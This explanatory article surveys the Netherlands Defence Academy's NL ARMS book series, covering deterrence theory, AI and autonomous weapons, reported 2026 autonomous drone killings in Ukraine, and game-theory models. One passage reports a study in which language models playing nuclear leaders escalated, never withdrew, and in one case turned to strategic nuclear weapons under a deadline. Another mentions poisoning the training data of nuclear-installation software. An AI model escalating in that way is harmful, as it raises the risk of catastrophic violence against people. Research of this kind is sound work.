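# The Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies (NL ARMS) on technology, deterrence and control

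## The series, its volumes and the ideas they start from

The Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies, or NL ARMS, is a peer-reviewed series of books from the Faculty of Military Sciences of the Netherlands Defence Academy, which educates officers for the Dutch armed forces at Breda and Den Helder. Each volume has a single theme, its own team of editors, and chapters by the faculty's researchers and colleagues from elsewhere. Patrick Oonincx, a mathematician, is the editor-in-chief of the series and was also dean of the faculty when the 2020, 2021 and 2022 volumes appeared.

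Four of the volumes since 2020 relate to artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons and other new military technology. The 2020 volume, *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (Osinga and Sweijs, 2021), has 26 chapters on how states and other armed actors dissuade one another from attacking. The 2021 volume, *Compliance and Integrity in International Military Trade*, edited by Beeres, Bertrand and colleagues (2022), covers export control, the rules on sending abroad weapons and goods or technology with both civilian and military uses. *Towards a Data-Driven Military* (Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres, 2023) followed a year later and covers data and algorithms in military organisations. In June 2026, Dado, Janssen and colleagues (2026) published the newest volume, *Advances in Anti-Access and Area Denial (A2/AD)*, on how to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or stop them from operating freely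 inside it.

Most of the other volumes have less to do with technology. *The Dilemma of Leaving* (Noll, Osinga and colleagues, 2015) examined how military missions end, and *Organizing for Safety and Security in Military Organizations* (Beeres, Bakx and colleagues, 2016) looked at safety inside the forces. Volumes on non-kinetic capabilities (means other than physical force), coastal border control and officer education followed. Since 2022 the themes have been climate security, then non-state actors in *Who Owns War?* (2025), the volume for 2024, and then the rapid expansion of armed forces in *The Art of Scaling* (Zijderveld, Baudet and colleagues, 2025).

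NL ARMS began in 1997 with *The Bosnian experience*, which its library record lists as the first issue. J.L. Soeters and J.H. Rovers edited the book, a set of empirical studies of Dutch soldiers in the UN and NATO forces in Bosnia, for the Royal Netherlands Military Academy in Breda. Phillip Pattee, who reviewed the 2020 volume for the American journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, wrote that the series had appeared annually since 2015, but there was also a 2014 volume, *Optimal Deployment of Military Systems* (Oonincx and van der Wal 2014), on technology for military missions in the decade ahead. The 2015 date most likely comes from a change in distribution. T.M.C. Asser Press, a publisher in The Hague, distributed the 2014 book itself and handed distribution to Springer the year after, so an online search through Springer would show the series starting in 2015.

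Asser Press remained the publisher through the 2021 volume. Leiden University Press took over with the 2022 volume, and the character of the series changed at the same time. In the foreword to Pijpers and colleagues' book, Oonincx announced that every department of the faculty would now contribute to a shared theme drawn from society and the Ministry of Defence. The 2020 volume had authors from Israel, Russia, Iran, the United States and several European countries, while the 2022 volume takes its case studies from the Dutch defence organisation. This gives its authors access to maintenance records and planning problems that outsiders seldom see, but they are often writing about the plans of the ministry they work for.

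An NL ARMS volume's number is usually a year earlier than its copyright date. *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, published as an e-book on 3 December 2020, is NL ARMS 2020 but has a 2021 copyright date, and the book on military trade is NL ARMS 2021 but has a 2022 copyright date. Someone looking for "the 2021 book" from the Defence Academy can easily find *Military Operations and the Notion of Control Under International Law* instead, which Asser Press published as an e-book on 7 August 2020, also with a 2021 copyright date. That book is outside the NL ARMS series and is a *liber amicorum*, a collection of essays in honour of a colleague, Terry D. Gill, a scholar of the international law of military operations.

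Joop Voetelink, a lawyer at the faculty, co-edited both books, and "control" is a central word in each. In Beeres and colleagues' volume it mostly refers to what a government or firm may sell, and to whom. In the 21 chapters for Gill it covers authority over troops, detainees, occupied territory and the use of force, with autonomous weapons among the cases.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

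Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, wrote the opening chapter of Osinga and Sweijs' volume and defines deterrence there as a relation between two parties. A deters B from taking a specified step by convincing B that the costs will exceed the expected gains. In practice, this can fail in several ways. B may think A is bluffing, be distracted, or miss the threat among other events. A may not notice B's preparations until it is too late. If B does take the step, say by seizing a piece of territory, B then tries to deter A from retaking it, and A has to compel B to leave. Deterring and compelling are both forms of coercion, the use of threats or limited force to change what an opponent does.

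It is also hard to tell when deterrence has worked. If B does not act, A's threat may be the reason, but B may never have intended to act, or may have held back for reasons unrelated to A. Freedman raises this as a general difficulty. It applies especially to claims that a new weapon has strengthened deterrence, because anyone making such a claim is usually explaining why something did not happen.

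The idea of deterrence came from criminology. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh the likely punishment against the likely benefit, and proposed the word "determent". In the 1930s, strategists reasoned in much the same way about mass air raids. Nuclear weapons then made deterrence central to Western policy, especially after the Soviet Union tested an atomic device in August 1949. Freedman suspects that deterrence has stayed popular less because it is reliable than because it is respectable, since a state that deters can present itself as peaceful without looking weak.

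A can change B's calculation in two ways, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave them their standard names in 1961. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds. Suppose, for example, that B values a disputed island at 10 and thinks an invasion has an 80 per cent chance of success, for an expected gain of 8. A has threatened a reprisal that would inflict a loss of 20 on B, but B sees only a 30 per cent chance that A would carry it out, for an expected loss of 6. B therefore invades. A could deter B by denial if it fortified the island until B's estimated chance of success dropped to 50 per cent, which would lower the expected gain to 5. Without fortifying the island, A could deter B by punishment if it convinced B that the chance of a reprisal was 50 per cent, which would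 raise the expected loss to 10. Both methods depend on B's estimates, which may be inaccurate.

NATO spent much of the Cold War arguing over the balance between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. The Soviet Union and its allies had the larger conventional forces in Europe, so the alliance relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first. But carrying out that threat would risk the destruction of American cities for the sake of European ones, and it was never clear that the Soviet leadership would believe it. This is the problem of extended deterrence, the protection of third parties. Freedman says it stimulated more new deterrence theory than anything else. Stronger conventional forces offered an alternative through denial. Critics replied that such forces would be expensive, and that without a nuclear element Moscow might be tempted to probe.

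Denial has another advantage in the grey zone, which covers hostile acts short of open fighting, such as cyber operations and the use of proxies. Punishment requires A to know who was responsible, while a well-protected network resists intruders even if they are never identified.

### Four waves of research

The political scientist Robert Jervis sorted writing on deterrence into three waves in 1979, and Jeffrey Knopf added a fourth in 2010. Osinga and Sweijs take Knopf's scheme as a starting point for the 2020 volume.

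The first wave followed the Second World War, in response to the atomic bomb. The usual example is Bernard Brodie's *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but would now have to be averting them.

The second wave, in the late 1950s and the 1960s, worked by deduction and borrowed from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked whether two large nuclear arsenals would prevent each other's use. They showed that a well-designed surprise attack might destroy the other side's weapons before it could use them, which could give an advantage to whoever struck first. To be safe, each side therefore needed a second-strike capability, enough surviving weapons to retaliate after the worst attack the enemy could make. Missile-carrying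 submarines, which are very hard to find, eventually provided that capability.

In the 1970s a third wave of scholars set out to test these deductions against history. Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) examines actual crises, and others used psychology to question whether leaders calculate in the way the theory requires. In 1977 Patrick Morgan distinguished immediate deterrence, an attempt to stop a particular attack that looks likely, from general deterrence, the long, quiet condition in which an opponent has stopped thinking of attack as a serious option. The evidence from case studies is biased because successful deterrence tends to leave no crisis to study. Most of the cases are crises, in which, as Freedman points out, deterrence is already barely working.

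The fourth wave came after the Cold War and concerned weaker but less familiar opponents: Saddam Hussein, Slobodan Milošević and, after September 2001, terrorist groups. Because attackers who are willing to die have little to fear from punishment, some researchers studied how to deter the people who provide money and safe houses, who may fear it a great deal. Freedman finds this research broader and less coherent than earlier work, because it no longer centred on one large problem.

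The scheme is useful, but it does not define every wave by the same criterion. A new weapon defines the first wave, research methods define the second and third, and a type of opponent defines the fourth. It is therefore unclear in advance what would count as a fifth wave, which is the question Osinga and Sweijs set for their contributors.

Most of those contributors met at a workshop in the Castle of Breda from 9 to 11 February 2020. The book opens with Freedman's history and closes with a conclusion by the two editors, and the 24 chapters between them fall into five parts. The first, on concepts, runs from conventional and nuclear deterrence to deterrence across domains, which uses threats in one sphere, such as trade or cyberspace, to deter actions in another. The second covers Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Indian, Pakistani and Iranian practice, and the third covers insurgents, terrorists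 and other non-state actors. The fourth, on new instruments, deals with sanctions, societal resilience and cyber operations, and ends with Alex Wilner and Casey Babb's chapter on artificial intelligence. The last, on rationality, psychology and emotion, opens with Roy Lindelauf's chapter on game theory and algorithms. The editors acknowledged that these two chapters had little evidence to draw on in 2020, and described the debate about AI and deterrence as taking place largely "in an empirical vacuum". Pattee, who praised the book's clarity and the decision not to recommend policies, conceded that practitioners might find no truly new ideas in it, but argued that this kind of theory looks back at practice in order to improve it.

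### The human and the loop

Debates about AI in weapons use terms from control engineering. A loop is a repeated cycle in which a system gathers data, processes them, selects an action and carries it out. In Pijpers and colleagues' volume, Erik Theunissen describes such a loop for aircraft that must avoid collisions, along with a version in which a human supervisor can intervene. With weapons, the question is what part a person plays in the cycle that ends in an attack.

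A human is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen the target. The Reaper, a large American drone, works this way. Its crew may be on the other side of the world, but they choose the target and release the missile.

A human is on the loop when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch-designed naval gun that defends ships against incoming missiles at very short range, can work this way. Once the crew have switched it to automatic, its radar finds the threat, its computer ranks it against any others and the gun opens fire. This is left to a machine because a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds, too little time for anyone to consider each shot. Supervision is limited for the same reason, as an officer can switch the gun off but would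 have to see the mistake and react within those few seconds. The arrangement is tolerable mostly because very little that flies straight at a warship at that speed is harmless.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon, operates with the human out of the loop. It is a small uncrewed aircraft carrying a warhead. It flies to an area and circles for hours, searching for signals from air-defence radars. When it detects a signal that matches its stored list, it dives on the source and explodes. People decide whether to launch it, where to send it and which signals it should look for, but nobody confirms the particular radar before it attacks.

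The Harpy therefore fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. It dates from around 1990 and needs no machine learning, only a receiver and a list of signals. Its more sophisticated successor, the Harop, carries a camera and a data link so that an operator can choose the target and call off the attack. A weapon's autonomy is thus partly a design choice and does not simply increase with technical progress. Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether people who set the area and the list of signals hours beforehand have exercised human control, meaning the judgement and power to intervene that law or policy may require when force is used.

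## How artificial intelligence may change deterrence

Alex Wilner and Casey Babb of Carleton University in Ottawa wrote the 2020 volume's chapter on AI, *New Technologies and Deterrence* (2021), which they call an exercise in "structured speculation". They start from what machine learning could do around 2020 and consider how states might use it to threaten and dissuade one another. Most of the chapter brings together other people's arguments, and nearly every claim is qualified with "may" or "might". Some of these claims can now be checked against later events.

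### Hyper-coercion

Intelligence staff collect far more data than they can read. Software can find links between scattered items that no analyst would notice in time, so commanders learn sooner what an opponent is doing and have more ways to respond. Wilner and Babb borrow the term "hyperwar" from Darrell West and John Allen to describe fighting at this pace. They use "hyper-coercion" to mean the ability to "foresee and forestall an adversary's next move".

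Suppose state B is preparing to land troops on an island it disputes with state A. A uses software to compare B's fuel purchases, radio traffic and ship movements with those before earlier exercises, and the results indicate that this time a landing is likely. A sends ships into the strait before B is ready, and B calls off the operation. If this happens several times, B may stop planning landings because it expects A to detect each one in advance. Wilner and Babb call the result "AI-enhanced general deterrence".

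Predicting an adversary's move is not enough to deter it. In the weeks before February 2022, the US government publicly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. A state also needs the means to block the move, and the adversary has to believe that the state's predictions are good. Wars are also rare, so a program trained on the adversary's past behaviour has few examples of war to learn from, and the adversary can change its habits once it knows that the state is watching.

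### Five ways it could fail

Wilner and Babb also see five ways in which the same technology could undermine deterrence. The most serious, which comes from workshops RAND held in 2017 on the security problems of 2040, involves nuclear weapons. If a nuclear state believes, even wrongly, that a rival's AI can find all its launchers, it can no longer count on a second strike. It then has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons, or to build many more. Wilner and Babb accept that nobody could find every launcher in 2020. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats nuclear instability as a neglected but hypothetical risk of AI development.

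AI might also favour the attacker. Wilner and Babb rely on Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who expects speed and precision to help offence more than defence. (They call him Keith Payne, which is the name of an American nuclear strategist.) If defences cannot hold, states have to fall back on deterrence by punishment, as they did in the Cold War.

In a "flash war", two states' automated systems would react to each other, and a small error could grow into fighting that nobody had chosen. It would resemble the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged within minutes. Wilner and Babb cite a fictional account by Matthew Price and colleagues of a two-hour war between the United States and China in 2024, in which leaders short of time rely on advice from AI. If a program makes the decision through an opaque imitation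 of human reasoning, a threat designed to influence a person may not work.

Speed also creates pressure to strike first. If each side's software keeps adapting to the other's, a weakness found in the morning may be gone by the afternoon, so the side that finds it has to exploit it immediately or lose the chance.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn both players predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when each side found the other credible. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. One model that was passive in open-ended games became willing to use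 strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This supports the worry about time pressure, and the results on threats suggest that credible threats between machines might not keep the peace. But the models had nothing real to lose, Payne wrote the rules that decided who won, and there were only 21 games.

AI power is also hard to measure. B can count A's missiles or watch a test launch, but it cannot assess an algorithm that way, and A cannot hand over its algorithm to prove how good it is. B may therefore underrate A and attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that current assessments of AI are so imprecise that rivals are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, which is dangerous if each concludes that it is ahead.

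This is a serious difficulty for hyper-coercion, because it only deters an opponent who knows how good A's predictions are. Wilner and Babb write that states will have to find "creative ways" to show their capability, but do not say what these might be. The most likely way is to act on the predictions, as A does in the island example, but each success also gives B a clue about what A can see.

### Cheap technology and swarms

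Private firms develop most AI, largely for civilian markets, and Wilner and Babb found no public evidence that any military had better systems than the leading companies. A state can keep technology from its own laboratories to itself for years, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz points out, but a commercial product soon reaches other buyers. Weak states and armed groups could therefore gain new means of coercing strong states. They might threaten to release a fabricated video of a candidate for office, or keep uncrewed submarines armed with nuclear or chemical weapons at sea to deter a first strike. Wilner and Babb concede that the submarine idea may be fanciful.

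Swarms could also help the weaker side. A warship with 60 interceptor missiles will run out against 100 drones even if every missile hits, and the drones may be much cheaper than the missiles. Wilner and Babb call such attacks saturation tactics. Horowitz suggests that cheap autonomous drones, coordinating at machine speed, might undermine the expensive ships and aircraft that rich states depend on.

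### Attack, defence and credibility

Wilner and Babb argue that AI should favour offence, but also that it could strengthen deterrence by denial. Faster and more accurate defensive weapons would protect territory, and better monitoring would keep intruders out of networks. They reconcile the two claims by saying that AI helps punishment "under other conditions", but do not say what these are. Swarms can serve either side, since the drones that overwhelm a warship could also sink a landing fleet. If a defending swarm cut B's chance of taking the island from 80 to 50 per cent, an attacking swarm might raise it back to 80. The outcome depends on the size of each effect, which Wilner and Babb do not estimate. They lean towards offence but make no net prediction, so almost any outcome would be consistent with their argument.

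Wilner and Babb are more definite about credibility. They argue that a state that can send machines on dangerous missions has fewer casualties to fear, so its opponents should find its threats more believable. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues the reverse, that a state that risks only machines has less to lose and so cannot show as much resolve. Wilner and Babb mention his argument in a footnote but do not answer it.

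Gartzke's objection depends on what B can infer from the risks A takes. If A stations 5,000 soldiers on an ally's border, it puts their lives at risk, and B can infer that A cares about the ally. A state that cared very little could also station drones there, so B would learn almost nothing from them. The two arguments probably apply to different threats. Machines make the threat of a limited strike more believable because A would lose little by carrying it out. They do much less to convince B that A would keep fighting once its own people began to die, which is what B most needs to know when the stakes are high.

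Automation may also make a threat more credible by removing human control. A leader who lets a machine decide on a nuclear launch cannot easily back down, so an opponent may take the threat more seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in *Out of the Loop* with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, with different versions of a Russian warning to NATO countries against giving certain kinds of help. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. Automated threats had some further advantage over threats under human control, but the evidence was inconsistent across the three studies. The public also favoured military spending more after automated threats than after vague ones, so a state that used automated threats might later face a better-armed opponent. The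 experiments used hypothetical threats and did not test whether sparing soldiers' lives makes a threat more believable.

### The evidence in the chapter

With little research to draw on, Wilner and Babb took several of their more striking statements from unnamed experts they interviewed in January 2019 at two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for a New American Security. One expert said that "China is crushing in the actual application of AI". These experts may be well informed, but readers cannot check what they know.

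The only measured effect in the chapter comes from the Chinese city of Jinan, where cameras with facial recognition identify jaywalkers. Roadside screens can display an offender's details, and the system can issue a fine automatically. Wilner and Babb report that jaywalking fell by 90 per cent, and suggest that similar surveillance might deter terrorists and foreign spies. They do not say over what period it fell, at how many crossings, or compared with what. Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about spies, who have far more to gain than the few seconds a jaywalker saves, and who can prepare for the cameras or work somewhere else.

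Their other case is iBorderCtrl, a European Union project that ran a field test in 2019 at border crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. A computer-generated figure questioned travellers while software looked for brief facial expressions that might reveal a lie. Wilner's team drew sensible lessons from its study of AI at European borders, such as that people may adapt or shift their activity elsewhere. But Wilner and Babb give no figures for how many liars the software caught or how many people it deterred from trying to cross.

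### Moral asymmetry and the events of 2026

Wilner and Babb expected states to differ over whether a machine may kill without a human decision. They described the United States and several European allies as reluctant to allow this, and China, Russia and Israel as possibly more willing. This "moral asymmetry" could make it harder for allies with different rules to fight together or share data. It could also benefit a state that announced its willingness to use autonomous weapons, because opponents would have more to fear. Other states might then hide their own rules so that nobody could exploit those rules.

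In the summer of 2026, reports of fully autonomous attacks emerged from both sides of the war in Ukraine. The primary report on the Ukrainian case is a New Scientist article of 10 June, summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the magazine about a test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and attacked without further human input. Nobody seems to have watched the attack. Tom's Hardware reports that the estimate of the damage, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", was based on what human-piloted drones found afterwards. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy,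 who was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, has an interest in making Ukrainian drones sound effective.

There is physical evidence in the Russian case. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that it had an experimental autonomous targeting system. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the account rests on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Wreckage can show that a drone was able to choose a target, but it is harder to tell from it whether a person chose the target instead. It can also show where the parts came from. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the computer on board was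 made by Nvidia, which does not sell it in Russia, and that buyers can find it on resale markets. Wilner and Babb predicted this kind of commercial spread.

If both accounts are accurate, Wilner and Babb were right that such weapons would see wider use, but the moral divide was less clear than they expected. Ukraine supports United Nations resolutions on the role of humans in the use of force, but its test came about two years before the Russian attack. A country fighting for survival may not keep to the position it takes in peacetime diplomacy. Neither case shows that autonomous weapons deter. The Ukrainian test was not public for two years, so it could hardly have worked as a public threat, and ten drones are too few to test the argument about saturation.

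Wilner and Babb also thought the ethics of Western AI engineers would help determine what Western forces could do with AI. One of their interviewees estimated that fewer than ten thousand people shape each new generation of AI, and wondered what would happen if they refused to help: "what if we just walk?" Chinese firms, by contrast, seemed eager to work with their government or had no choice.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain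 risk, which allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

In August, a federal judge in California found one of the US government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk unlawful, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

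As Wilner and Babb foresaw, a Western firm, Anthropic, tried to set ethical limits, but the government excluded it rather than accept them. Such limits constrain the military only if rival suppliers insist on them too. Anthropic can still refuse to supply the Pentagon, so it is not compelled in the way Wilner and Babb describe in China. But refusing has become expensive, and the difference between the two systems is smaller than it looked in 2020.

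### Cyber deterrence and the fifth wave

Research on deterrence in cyberspace has a longer but discouraging record. Stefan Soesanto and Max Smeets (2021), in *Cyber Deterrence*, trace it back to American war games in the 1990s, whose participants already asked how to threaten an attacker they could not identify. Publications peaked at 480 in 2016, by a count that includes texts where "cyber" and "deterrence" appear pages apart. Scholars still disagree on whether states can deter cyber attacks much like other attacks, need a separate theory for cyberspace, or cannot deter them at all. The United States has meanwhile moved towards "persistent engagement", which means constantly contesting opponents' operations instead of holding back and threatening to retaliate. Soesanto and Smeets judge that cyber deterrence theory is still stuck between the first and second waves for lack of large datasets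 and thorough case studies. Research on AI and deterrence could easily stall too, since AI capabilities are also secret and hard to demonstrate.

In their conclusion to the volume, Osinga and Sweijs find that a fifth wave of deterrence research "is in fact emerging", though it is at an early stage. They date it from 2010 and say its central question is how to deter "composite challenges", which combine different kinds of threat. Their fifth wave covers every domain and every type of actor, in war and outside it. This definition would include almost any recent study of deterrence, so their finding is hard to dispute. They are also inconsistent about the earlier waves. Their table places game theory in the second wave and case studies in the third, but a passage in the text places them in the first and second.

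Osinga and Sweijs acknowledge weaknesses in the new research. Authors seldom specify whether they mean to deter a leader, a circle of advisers or a whole state, and few check whether the target received and understood the threat. Many stretch "deterrence" to cover compelling and persuading. The editors also fear that strategists will not keep up with the technical detail of newer fields.

Reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Pattee, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, found "no weak articles", though he thought the book too long for busy policymakers and advised readers who already knew the theory to start with the conclusion. Michael Rühle was more sceptical in NATO Review. He objected that Sweijs and Samuel Zilincik's chapter on deterrence across domains gave no indication that its new concepts work, and warned that new terminology would not keep the fifth wave from being a "short-lived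 fashion". He mentioned the AI chapter only in a list of topics. HCSS, the Hague research centre where Sweijs is director of research, republished his review.

Jan-Leendert Voetelink, a retired lieutenant colonel, reviewed the book in the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator (2021). He praised its coherence but noted that its contributors do not debate one another, and asked where the conflicting results were. The chapters on AI support his observation. Wilner and Babb fear that opaque calculations of what a rational opponent would do could undermine deterrence, while in the next chapter Roy Lindelauf expects weapon systems to rely on game theory and wants more research on it.

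## Game theory, data and algorithms in military decisions

Roy Lindelauf, a former Apache helicopter pilot who works on quantitative intelligence analysis at the Defence Academy, wrote *Nuclear Deterrence in the Algorithmic Age* (2021) partly to defend game theory against critics who say real leaders do not behave as its models predict. He thinks these critics misunderstand the models, which are a guide to what a decision-maker ought to do and so are not refuted when a leader does something else. He adds that formal models can correct biases in human judgement, and that algorithms, many of them based on game theory, will probably play a part in nuclear decisions. He concludes that strategists still need rational deterrence theory, which assumes each side weighs losses against gains.

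### The patrol game

Lindelauf introduces the theory with an example about police work. Smugglers land drugs on an island at one of two places, A or B. A shipment is two kilos at A and one kilo at B. The police can watch only one place at a time. If they always watched A, the smugglers would use B.

Let p be the probability that the police watch A. The smugglers then expect to lose 2p kilos on a landing at A and 1 − p kilos on a landing at B, and will choose the lower. The police do best when the two are equal, so 2p = 1 − p and p = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the smugglers should use A a third of the time. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The police then seize 2/3 of a kilo per watch on average, or about 66 kilos in 100 watches. In practice, they could roll a die before each watch and go to B on any number from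 one to four.

The police watch A, the more valuable place, less often than B. The smugglers lose twice as much in each seizure at A, so a smaller chance of being caught there is enough to deter them. If the police split their time equally, the smugglers would move to B and the average seizure would fall to half a kilo.

This answer holds only if the smugglers want to lose as little as possible. Real smugglers might care more about how much they land. They would then compare the 2(1 − p) kilos they expect to land at A with the p kilos they expect to land at B, and the police should watch A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but the police have to know what the smugglers want before they can use it.

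### The chicken game

Lindelauf models a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, in which two teenagers drive straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. Swerving represents holding back, and driving on represents a nuclear attack. From best to worst, the outcomes for each side are attacking while the other holds back, mutual restraint, being attacked without attacking, and mutual attack. Lindelauf gives only this ranking, so the payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first in each pair.

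| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one side attacks and the other gives way. Lindelauf says that this does not represent reality, and he mentions only in a footnote a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. The mixed equilibrium deserves more attention because it is the only one in which two identical states behave the same way.

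Suppose B attacks with probability q. A expects 2 − q from holding back and 3(1 − q) from attacking. These are equal when q = 1/2, so each side attacks half the time and both attack in a quarter of crises. If a mutual attack gives each side −10 instead of 0, A expects 3 − 13q from attacking. Then q falls to 1/12 and the chance that both attack to 1/144.

A more terrible war is therefore less likely, but the risk never reaches zero. This is the basic idea of nuclear deterrence. Over 100 separate crises, a risk of 1/144 in each gives about an even chance of at least one mutual attack. If the payoff for a mutual attack is −10,000, the risk per crisis is about one in 100 million. Nobody can measure which figure is right. The calculation also assumes that both sides know all the payoffs and choose once, at the same moment.

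Even the ranking is doubtful, because it puts attacking a passive rival above peace, which is probably wrong for most nuclear states. If both sides instead prefer peace and the rest of the ranking stands, each does better by not attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

Lindelauf agrees that such models are extreme simplifications, and points to later work that relaxes their assumptions. In repeated games, players can reward or punish past behaviour. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. John Harsanyi developed games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who studied disarmament, showed that players can benefit from secret information only to the extent that they reveal it. This matters for hyper-coercion because a state that acts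 on every good prediction reveals what it can see, so it may do better to let some of its opponent's moves succeed.

### Does the defence of game theory work?

Lindelauf's distinction between advice and prediction works well for the patrol game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Police who watch A one third of the time will seize 2/3 of a kilo on average wherever the smugglers land, so they do not need to predict where that will be. The chicken game offers no such guarantee. With mutual attack at −10, a state that follows the mixed equilibrium against an opponent that always attacks can expect a payoff of only about 0.08, whereas it would get 1 by holding back. Good advice about deterrence depends on what the opponent will do, so it does matter if the models predict badly.

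Another of his examples is a model by Stephen Quackenbush and Frank Zagare in which a challenger moves first and a defender then resists or concedes. If conflict is the worst outcome for both, the defender will concede, so the challenger should always attack. Yet relations between nuclear equals have been fairly stable. Lindelauf replies that different payoffs easily resolve this paradox, and they do, because a challenger will hold back if it knows the defender would rather fight than concede. But if analysts can change the payoffs whenever a model fails, no event will count against the theory, so they need independent evidence about the payoffs.

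He expects algorithms to enter nuclear affairs through target selection, autonomous systems such as Russia's nuclear-powered undersea drone, and attacks on the software of nuclear installations, for example by planting false training data. For targeting he recommends tools such as the Shapley value, which averages a target's contribution over every order in which a planner could add the targets to a list.

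Suppose a commander has two missiles and three possible targets, two radars and a command post. The radars cover the same sector, so destroying both is worth 6 but destroying only one is worth nothing. The command post is worth 4 by itself. The Shapley values are 4 for the command post and 3 for each radar. A commander who followed this ranking would hit the command post and one radar, for a total of 4, although hitting both radars would be worth 6. The example shows why, as Lindelauf says, planners have to allow for limited capacity.

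The step from algorithms to deterrence theory is the weakest in his argument. He points out that some machine learning has the mathematical form of a game, such as when two neural networks train against each other. But an engineer can understand that without a theory of how states deter one another. The software now entering military planning also often works differently. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Thunderforge, an American defence project that uses language models, simulations and wargames to help staff plan operations. A language model does not normally calculate an equilibrium before it recommends a move, and the models in Payne's simulated crises often responded to threats by escalating. Officers who use such systems would still benefit from some game theory, if only to question the assumptions about an opponent's goals that are built into the software.

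### Bias and emotion

The next two chapters of the 2020 volume are about how people really decide. Tom Bijlsma, who teaches military management at the academy, describes six mental shortcuts, including anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information) and confirmation (noticing mainly what fits an existing belief). His best example is Pearl Harbor. American officers thought little of Japanese pilots and expected a war between surface fleets, so they missed many weak signals of an air attack. Their patrol aircraft searched only to the south, where the nearest Japanese naval base was, but the attack came from the north. An informant from the Japanese consulate had driven up a hill every morning to see which way the patrols flew.

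This example also supports Lindelauf. If the Americans had chosen the direction of their patrols by rolling dice, the informant would have had little useful information to report.

Bijlsma also covers prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which holds that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain but accept them when they face a loss. Given a choice between a certain loss of 5 and an even chance of losing 10 or nothing, many will gamble, although the average loss is the same. It should therefore be easier to deter a state from seizing new territory than from recovering territory it believes it has lost. A state that regards a disputed island as stolen may invade at odds that would deter a state that merely wanted the island.

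He advises knowing both yourself and your opponent well, and working in a group whose members are willing to disagree. He does not expect careful analysis to remove bias altogether.

Samuel Zilincik and Isabelle Duyvesteyn treat emotion as central to deterrence. They argue that the emotion a threat causes depends on how the target interprets it, whereas early theorists assumed that threats cause fear and that fear causes restraint. Fear tends to make people pessimistic and cautious, but anger makes them optimistic and more willing to take risks, so a leader who sees a threat as an insult may become harder to deter. Happiness can have similar effects to anger, so concessions might make an opponent overconfident.

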